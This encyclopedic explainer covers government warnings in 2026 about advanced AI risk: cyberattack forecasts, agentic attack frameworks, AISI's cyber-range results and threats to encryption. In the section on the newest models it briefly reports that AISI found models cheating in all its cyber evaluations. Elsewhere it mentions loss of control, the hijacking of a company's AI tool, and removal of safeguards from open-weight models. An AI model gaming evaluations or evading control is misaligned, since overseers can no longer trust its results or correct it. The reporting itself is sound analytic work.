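# Government warnings about advanced AI risk and whole-of-society preparedness

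## Who issues warnings about AI, and what kinds there are

During 2026, government bodies that usually work in secret or write for specialists began telling the public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. In June, the heads of cyber security agencies in five countries told company boards that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The warnings became more frequent in late autumn. Between 30 November and 5 December, Britain's prime minister told members of parliament that AI could outpace humans' ability to control it, and the US National Security Agency told the operators of classified networks to speed up a change of encryption. In the same period, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service spoke of potentially catastrophic risks, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) described computer break-ins that software carries out from start to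 finish.

An engineer at a water company should draw different lessons from these warnings than a finance minister does, even though together they sound like a single warning. Most contain no direct requests for a pensioner with an online bank account.

An official warning is a public statement by a state body that a harm is possible or likely, meant to change what its audience does. This definition excludes confidential briefings, tables of past cyberattacks that offer no advice, and warnings from companies. For example, in an open letter that CBS News covered in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, more than 100 signatories said that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter was a warning, but not an official one, because it did not come from a state body.

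### Some basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in spring may no longer be there by winter.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. When the FBI writes of "SI-driven" attacks, it means attacks that use AI, whether or not that AI is smarter than people.

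Most of the warnings concern software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, such as a login page that treats a specially written line of text as a command. An exploit is a working way to attack through the flaw, and a patch is the update that removes it. Once anyone finds a vulnerability, attackers race to write an exploit before defenders install a patch, and AI can speed up both sides. An AI-enabled attack is one where AI did a material part of the work. People disagree about how much is material, and they often make the judgement early. Before the investigation had finished, Britain's prime minister described a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature.

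Critical national infrastructure is the set of systems a country cannot do without, such as power, water, health, payments and communications.

### The bodies that speak

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), gathers intelligence abroad for the British government, largely by recruiting agents who pass it secrets. Its chief said in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025) that the service now had to be fluent in technology as well as expert on hostile states, because advanced technologies would speed up every threat. She also promised that MI6 would keep speaking publicly. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does comparable work for the United States. Such services may learn what a hostile government intends, but they can seldom say how they learned it.

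Britain's MI5 works against terrorism and foreign spying within the country. The FBI does the same job in the United States and is also a federal police force. It investigates computer crime and can collect the traces that an intruder left on victims' machines.

Signals intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications and protect their own government's. GCHQ does this for Britain and the National Security Agency (NSA) for the United States. Breaking codes also gives these agencies a good idea of which codes are weak. GCHQ's public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises everyone from ministries to families. The nearest American equivalent to the NCSC is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body that helps federal civilian agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators.

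These agencies cooperate through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six officials signed the June statement to company boards, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Two signed for the United States, one from the NSA and one from CISA, and one signed for each of the other countries.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer sort of body, is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. AISI tests frontier AI models rather than running spies or investigating crimes, and its evidence resembles laboratory evidence. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that AISI researchers had found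 the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Tests like these can show what a model is able to do, but a government needs its other agencies to find out who will use it and against whom.

### Four kinds of warning

A **strategic warning** concerns a developing danger with no fixed date or target. The speaker is usually an agency head or a minister, and the audience is people who control money, law or the design of technology. On 5 December 2026 Metreweli told the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, that MI6 was tracking ways in which AI might help rogue actors build weapons or attack infrastructure. She urged AI developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns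 of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Listeners could not check what MI6 had seen, so they had to judge her record and motives. A strategic warning is meant to change its audience's priorities, and it is hard to prove wrong because it gives no date.

The Five Eyes statement belongs here too, even though it contains five practical steps, including faster patching and tighter control over who can access important systems. The signatories wrote that the steps "are not new". They wanted boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and to give their security staff authority and money.

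In a **threat assessment**, analysts estimate how likely a harm is over a stated period. Planners, officials and security managers use the estimate to set budgets and decide what to protect first. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, for example, covers current trends in AI-enabled threats and projects them to 2028. In the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, analysts judged AI "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. British intelligence analysts tie such words to ranges on a common scale, where "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

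The grades are based on secret reporting and on counts of reported attacks. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These counts depend on victims reporting attacks, and they cover all cyberattacks, whether or not AI was involved.

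One merit of an assessment is that it can turn out wrong. On 3 November the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware (hostile software) would feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly added that this was a forecast and not evidence of a past attack. People who repeat a forecast tend to drop grades such as "highly likely", and sometimes the agency itself does. In the headline of *Cyber chief*, a news item from the same month, the NCSC simply described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

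A **technical advisory** tells system owners which steps to take. Investigators and engineers write it for other engineers. It includes more evidence than other kinds of warning because readers need that evidence to act. In November the FBI sent out a "FLASH" alert that criminals had used ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing defences, to break into systems. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted the alert. The bureau described the intruders' techniques, gave technical traces of their activity, and reported that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

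The FBI followed this on 5 December with a public notice on automated attacks in general. The notice listed 102 internet addresses linked to the attackers (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI asked organisations to let their systems revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. The notice named no victims, and it did not identify the culprits either (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Organisations could use the notice to defend their networks, but outsiders could not tell from it how widespread the attacks were.

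The NCSC published something similar on 24 November, after organisations in several sectors had reported break-ins that used tools of this type. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quoted the NCSC's statement that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

Some advisories are written for a very narrow audience. The NSA's notice of 2 December on encryption made headlines around the world, but the agency wrote it for the owners, operators and suppliers of "national security systems". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explained that these are systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified data. Members of the public who read about the notice did not need to do anything in response.

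**Household advice** gives people without technical staff plain instructions, such as how to secure an account or cope with a failed service. It usually comes from cyber agencies and civil emergency bodies. They present little evidence because few readers could assess it, so the advice works only if people trust the source. It often accompanies a broader warning. In Doha, Metreweli told individuals, as well as governments and businesses, to prepare for digital disruption and pointed people in Britain to the NCSC's guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026).

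Real documents mix these kinds of warning. The FBI's December notice, for example, lists addresses but also makes the strategic claim that ARTEX is "one example of a broader shift". As a workable rule, the table below classifies each warning by the action that takes up most of it.

### The main warnings, December 2025 to December 2026

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question him. The Prime Minister's Office set out his message in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the AISI letter behind it. On 2 December, the NSA issued its encryption advisory and a calmer joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. Matishak and Martin covered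 both in *Feds* (2026).

| Date | Issuer | Kind | Harm named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec 2025 | Chief of MI6 | Strategic warning | Advanced technology speeding up every threat | Metreweli |
| 22 Jun 2026 | Five Eyes cyber agencies | Strategic warning | Faster, larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks | NSA |
| 3 Nov 2026 | NCSC | Threat assessment | AI-powered malware in an attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | IBTimes UK |
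| 13 Nov 2026 | FBI | Technical advisory | Automated break-ins with ARTEX | Constantin |
| 24 Nov 2026 | NCSC | Technical advisory | Cheap, persistent attacks on familiar weaknesses | Martin |
| 30 Nov 2026 | AISI (letter dated 29 Nov) | Strategic warning | Loss of control | The Straits Times |
| 30 Nov 2026 | UK prime minister | Strategic warning | Loss of control; AI-enabled cyberattacks | Prime Minister's Office |
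| 2 Dec 2026 | NSA | Technical advisory | Weakened encryption | Matishak and Martin |
| 2 Dec 2026 | NSA, CISA and Office of the National Cyber Director | Strategic warning | Weakened encryption, though no immediate and widespread threat | Matishak and Martin |
| 5 Dec 2026 | Chief of MI6 | Strategic warning | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure and encryption, loss of control | CBS News |
| 5 Dec 2026 | FBI | Technical advisory | Largely automated cyberattacks | Constantin |

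Loss of control, in the table, means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### Two hard cases

Burnham warned MPs by reading from a letter that his own government's AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him. The letter, dated 29 November, was at first advice to a minister, which falls outside the definition of an official warning. It became an official warning the next afternoon, when the government published it at Burnham's request. His own statement also meets the definition, because he used it to press AI companies and other governments to act.

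The two warnings share most of their evidence on loss of control, so they are not independent findings on that risk. Burnham had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so some of what he knew came from the companies. He mainly added authority, through a new cabinet committee and a plan for an international agreement. The institute's directors had written in their letter that they "remain highly uncertain". Burnham read this aloud to the committee, but his office left it out of its press release and kept his line about "a dangerous tipping point". The letter is a better guide than the prime minister's statement to how sure the experts were, though the statement better shows what the government meant to do.

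Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reported that the NSA made its public call after AI developers privately told the US government about weaknesses in present-day encryption. A company's private disclosure becomes an official warning only when an agency tells its own audience to act on it, because the agency then has to answer for the advice.

It is less certain whether the NSA also vouches for the finding. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that an American official declined to name the companies and said only that the discovery differed from the theoretical result Anthropic had just published. The NSA employs people who could check the mathematics, but outsiders had not seen the discovery and could not tell how significant it was. They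 could read the NSA's instructions, but as Matishak and Martin pointed out, the agency did not say there that anyone had broken or weakened the methods it wanted removed.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others then publicly backed the government's push for stronger protection, as CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Their support is good evidence that the industry will help with the upgrade, but it does very little to confirm the finding, which some of these companies may have supplied.

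## Warnings that AI will make cyberattacks faster and more common

The Five Eyes statement of 22 June 2026 was the broadest of the year's warnings about cyberattacks. Stephanie Crowe signed for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne of the NCSC for the United Kingdom, and David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen of CISA for the United States. All of them except Andersen work inside a signals intelligence agency, according to the list of parent agencies in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, so they can presumably read secret reporting on what hostile states and criminals do with AI.

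In the text the NSA published, the six officials wrote that they expected frontier AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." That timeline applies to a change in what AI models can do and does not forecast how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will cause. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a trade-press story from the same week, took it to mean that powerful hacking models would reach the general public within the year, which the officials did not write. They were vaguer about the attacks themselves, writing that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

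The officials gave no figures, cases or sources for these claims, and CyberScoop pointed out that they did not refer to classified material either. A company director who had only the statement would have had to take it on trust.

Public evidence existed by then. AISI tracked the longest cyber task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, and calculated how quickly that length doubled. It measured a task's length by timing human experts or asking them for an estimate. AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives the February doubling time as 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase in a year, compared with a little under threefold at the earlier pace. Two models that AISI tested in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

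AISI could no longer find the limits of the two new models, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the models completed nearly all of those. AISI also warned that the results do not show how the same skills would work against defended, real-world systems. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the April results had prompted international warnings about cyber risk. It did not name the Five Eyes statement, but the description fits, and the tests were probably a large part of the reason for the word "months" in that statement.

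Horne gave a later date elsewhere. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a London defence think tank's notice about a speech he gave that same month, includes the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. Both dates can be right if models improve within months and attackers take another year or two to use them widely, though the June statement does not mention such a delay.

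### The race between exploit and patch

The warning depends on the order of events after someone finds a software flaw. An attacker who knows of the flaw has to write a working exploit. The software's maker, once it knows, has to write and publish a patch, which every owner of an affected machine then has to install. Owners are at risk from the day a working exploit exists until they install the patch.

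If AI helps attackers write exploits faster, defenders have less time to install patches. Suppose, for example, that a software maker publishes a patch on the day a flaw becomes known, attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is open to attack for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day and the hospital changes nothing, it is open to attack for 29 days. To limit its exposure to 10 days again, it would have to install the patch within 11 days. A "zero-day" vulnerability, which attackers find before the maker does, is more dangerous because attacks can begin before any patch exists.

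AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits more than it speeds up installing patches. A model can search code and test possible attacks thousands of times on a private copy, where a failed attempt only uses computing time. It can also help the maker write the patch. But organisations install patches on machines that people are using, so someone has to check that the patch does not break anything, agree a time to switch the system off and get permission. The Five Eyes officials singled out "operational systems with long update cycles", such as the computers that run industrial machinery. Makers of very old equipment may have stopped issuing patches.

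The NCSC had set out this reasoning a year earlier, in its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027. It considered it highly likely that AI's most significant effect on cyber security would come from help with finding flaws and writing exploits. It also judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

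Breach statistics have moved in the direction the NCSC expected. An annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year before, making this more common than using stolen passwords. The increase only modestly supports the theory, because the share could have grown as other kinds of breach became less common, and the figure covers attackers with and without AI.

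### Attack figures before and after September

British figures showed little sign of a surge in cyberattacks up to the end of August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* reported the NCSC's counts for the year to August 2025. ITPro and *NCSC Annual Review*, from the technology trade body techUK, reported the counts for the following year.

| NCSC count, September to August | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
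| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6 per cent, and nationally significant incidents fell by 61 per cent. The fall may reflect better defences, luck or a change in how the NCSC sorts incidents.

The government surveys businesses directly each year, so its figures do not depend on victims coming forward. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reported that 43 per cent of businesses in the 2025–26 survey had suffered a breach or attack, about the same as the year before, and that the share hit by ransomware had dropped from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The survey cannot count attacks that firms never noticed, but it shows no sign of a surge in unreported attacks.

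On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, such as ARTEX, that connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools and let the models plan and adjust an attack. The rise is in incidents that organisations reported to the NCSC, which did not publish the number. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, gives it as "several". That is a marked rise from almost none, but still a small number compared with 1,831 reports a year.

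Better reporting could explain part of this. Several of these frameworks only became freely available in 2026, and a security team that has never heard of ARTEX may record an ARTEX break-in as an ordinary one. Another figure does not depend on victims' reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. This is a count of tools rather than attacks, and some of the tools will belong to companies testing their own defences. It is evidence that many people use the frameworks, but without an earlier count it cannot show how fast their use has grown.

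On 30 November Andy Burnham told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to the Straits Times, he referred to attacks, but the NCSC can count only those reported to it. He gave no totals, and his statement would be true even if the NCSC had received only four such reports between May and October and five in November. The FBI and the NCSC also both published descriptions of these tools in November, which would have helped victims to recognise and report them. His figure agrees with the NCSC's "marked rise", but it appears to come from the same reports, so it adds little independent support.

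Japan has much better data. Companies there must report a breach of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering it. The news site Nippon.com, in *Double Trouble*, counted 2,094 reports from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The commission received fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The news agency Jiji Press, in *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, gave 212 for July, 235 for August and 303 for September. Another 830 came in during the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September and fewer than six a day in the spring.

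These figures cover break-ins. The commission also receives reports of lost and misdirected documents, and the total for all breaches was 19,417 in fiscal 2025, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. That was down from 21,007 the year before, so Japanese organisations were not reporting more breaches of every kind.

Better reporting is a weak explanation for the October figure, because the law already required companies to report, and 22 of the cases each affected a million people or more, which would have been hard to conceal in any month. Double counting is a more serious problem. When intruders break into one cloud provider, many of its customers may each have to file a report, so the 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. Some of the break-ins will also have happened weeks before anyone discovered them. The count excludes financial and telecommunications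 firms, so it is not a national total.

In a separate count, the Japanese firm MM Research Institute recorded 193 incidents in October, 138 per cent more than in September and over four times as many as in June, according to TRT Haber's Turkish summary of a *Financial Times* story.

AI's share of the Japanese rise is harder to establish. Nippon.com reports that AI is widely believed to have played a role in many of the breaches, but gives no count. The Financial Times story also quoted David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, who compared reported cases per head in Japan and the United States. Japan's rate was about half the American rate from January to September, but 43 per cent higher than the American rate in October. People who attack American companies can download the same AI tools, so something particular to Japan, perhaps shared suppliers or a group of attackers who chose Japanese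 targets, must explain part of the jump.

On 5 December the FBI warned that it had observed largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The warning gave no count of attacks. The bureau's November alert had traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August, in industries from health care to semiconductors. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, a Turkish report on that alert, mentions an attack on a South Korean financial institution that exposed the details of about 67,000 people. Cases like this are good evidence that automated attacks happen in many places, but they cannot show how quickly such attacks are increasing, because investigators find more once they know what to look for.

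The FBI may have been a victim itself. The day before the warning, the New York Times reported that officials increasingly suspected that hackers linked to China had used ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. US agencies have not publicly confirmed that China was involved, and China has rejected the allegation.

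### What makes an attack "AI-enabled"

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows that the label can rest on little evidence. The department detected the intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution. On Saturday, with several still down, it confirmed "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that pensions and benefits were paid as normal and that the department had found no evidence of compromised personal details. The department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments because of the attack.

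By Monday Burnham was calling the attack AI-enabled. He had ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid check of cyber defences across government, but IBTimes UK noted that the government had not identified any AI tool or method. Burnham gave the attack's speed as a reason, which is some evidence of AI use, but attackers ran fast automated scripts long before they had language models. Within days, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* called the incident "an AI-powered hack" without qualification. A single attack cannot show a trend, and an outage at such a large ministry would have made the news in any year.

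The number of AI-enabled attacks depends on how much AI an attack must involve to count. If any use is enough, the total includes a criminal who polishes one email with a chatbot, and it will rise as chatbots become more popular. A stricter rule would count only attacks in which AI carried out steps of the break-in, which investigators can sometimes establish from the traces a tool leaves behind. Testing the Five Eyes forecast requires knowing whether attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI. That is harder to establish, and none of the autumn figures measure it.

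The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a difficult case under any of these rules. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

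An AI system did some of the work, so the theft counts as AI-enabled if that work was material, though outsiders cannot tell whether the thieves would have got the money without it. But the thieves spent months on the job and relied on deceiving people, which is nearly the opposite of the quick, cheap attacks that the Five Eyes officials described. The theft is better evidence that a company takes on a new risk when it gives an AI tool access to valuable systems. The $6.3 billion Binance theft is best listed separately in any tally of losses from AI-enabled attacks, because it would dominate the total.

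### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn used simpler methods than exploiting software flaws before they are patched. According to the agency, the frameworks were finding default or leaked passwords and carelessly configured systems, not exploiting even known vulnerabilities. Software patches do not fix unchanged passwords. Attacks became more common, as the Five Eyes officials had predicted, but so far in Britain that seems to be mainly because AI made it easy to search many systems continuously for simple mistakes.

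This fits the NCSC's wider finding that none of the AI use it observed in real attacks over the year enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The agency judged that attackers were more likely to use AI to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities, as the Associated Press reported in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. However, researchers had just used AI to discover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Horne said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, which he blamed on vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long.

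The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-driven attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This is encouraging, but many organisations do not follow good practice, and only a quarter of businesses in the government's survey had a formal incident response plan. Attackers with cheap tools also pick easy targets, so their successful break-ins will nearly always look preventable afterwards. The NCSC's finding describes the tools of autumn 2026, and more capable models may get past defences that would have stopped those tools.

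### What the newest models can do

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building as its hardest test of this kind. AISI gave Zero Energy stronger security than its weakly defended earlier simulation, The Last Ones, and did not plant a way in as it had in that one. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through.

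Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's simulation in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that ran to completion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The models received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gave the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

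Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and some of the network's protections were off for technical reasons. No security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The simulated network was small, with no staff and no cloud services, so it resembled few real companies. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide, and it treats the scores as a minimum. However, AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether it did.

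Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Both can be true because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted, the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

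Whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber ability depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". A model meets it if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's result comes close to the second condition, though in a simulation. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and found less capability. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular probably used different standards for "hardened", and most organisations would meet neither.

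Most criminals do not have these models. The NCSC has found attackers pairing the frameworks with open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and so can remove its safeguards. In July AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December Haigh put the gap at 4 to 6 months and said he expected open models as capable as Astra during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

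Open models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model that did not get as far. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. The autumn rise therefore probably came from models much less capable than the two that beat Zero Energy.

### Whether AI helps defenders more in the long run

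The Five Eyes officials expected AI to improve defence "over time", and the NCSC thinks automated defence will eventually be the best response to automated attack. There are good reasons to agree. A software maker can run the best available model over its own source code before release, while attackers usually don't have the source code and have to wait for the release. Once the maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the new version is safe from it. As long as open models lag behind, defenders also have a few months to use each new generation of models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The pilot of Project DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search British government code for vulnerabilities, found hundreds of potential issues.

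Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is less confident about the next few years. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he called it "an inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence struggles to keep up. Attackers lose little when an automated tool breaks something on a victim's network, but defenders who let software change a live system may cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Getting an organisation to accept that risk is more a political problem than a technical one. Chismon wants defenders to begin with the least risky actions, often ones where the AI only advises a person, and he wants more research into proving that such actions are low-risk.

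The NCSC also expects well-resourced organisations to benefit most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and become more attractive targets. Its long-term solution is technology that prevents whole classes of vulnerability, because people cannot find and patch flaws by hand as fast as machines discover them. A company that writes its own software can start on that now, but a water company whose control equipment can no longer be patched has to replace the equipment first. Until then, the NCSC advises disconnecting it from the internet.

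## Warnings that AI could weaken encryption

The attackers that the NCSC observed in the autumn got in through unchanged passwords and careless settings, which system owners can fix. A weakness in encryption would be harder to contain. The same few encryption methods protect bank logins, military networks and software updates, so one mathematical discovery could affect all of them. No later upgrade can protect messages that someone has already copied. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affected encryption in current use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies played down the immediate danger.

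### How public-key cryptography works

Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble messages. A shopper and a website that have never been in contact have no shared key, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on one over a connection that others may be able to monitor. Each side keeps a private key secret and has a public key that anyone may see. Calculating the public key from the private one is easy, but calculating the private key from the public one is extremely hard. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine.

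In RSA, one of the two main families of methods, the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone who can split the result back into the two primes can work out the private key. Most people can multiply 61 by 53 on paper, but finding the factors of 3,233 takes longer, and RSA keys commonly have 617 digits.

The other family uses elliptic curves. A computer takes a public point on a curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times under a special rule for addition, and publishes the resulting point. An attacker has to work out the secret number. Two popular curves, P-256 and Curve25519, use numbers about 256 bits (binary digits) long.

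Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of work have produced no fast solution. The best general methods need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break P-256, according to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language news item. A machine that performed a billion trillion steps a second would take about 11 billion years. If someone found a method that took 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the same machine would finish in 20 minutes. A system that is good at mathematics could therefore threaten encryption by finding such a method, without a better computer.

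### The RSA-896 record

AI agents helped break two public factoring records in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both were challenge numbers, published to test how hard factoring is. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

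The record is a good reason to retire any 1,024-bit keys still in use. It does not show that AI has found a better way to factor, because the improvement came from engineering. It is also weak evidence about the security of 2,048-bit keys, which are common today. The standard method for factoring numbers of this size is the number field sieve. By its usual formula, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much. The record has no bearing on elliptic curves.

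Engineers have coped with faster factoring before by using longer keys. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, pointed out that early versions of TLS, which protects web connections, allowed 512-bit RSA keys. The minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and to 2,048 bits in 2014. A much better factoring algorithm could make even very long keys unsafe, and the remedy then would be to switch to cryptography based on a different mathematical problem.

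### What post-quantum cryptography changes

Post-quantum cryptography makes that change. Cryptographers originally developed it to resist quantum computers, which are still experimental but could quickly break both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone builds a large enough one. The new methods run on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for several of them, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

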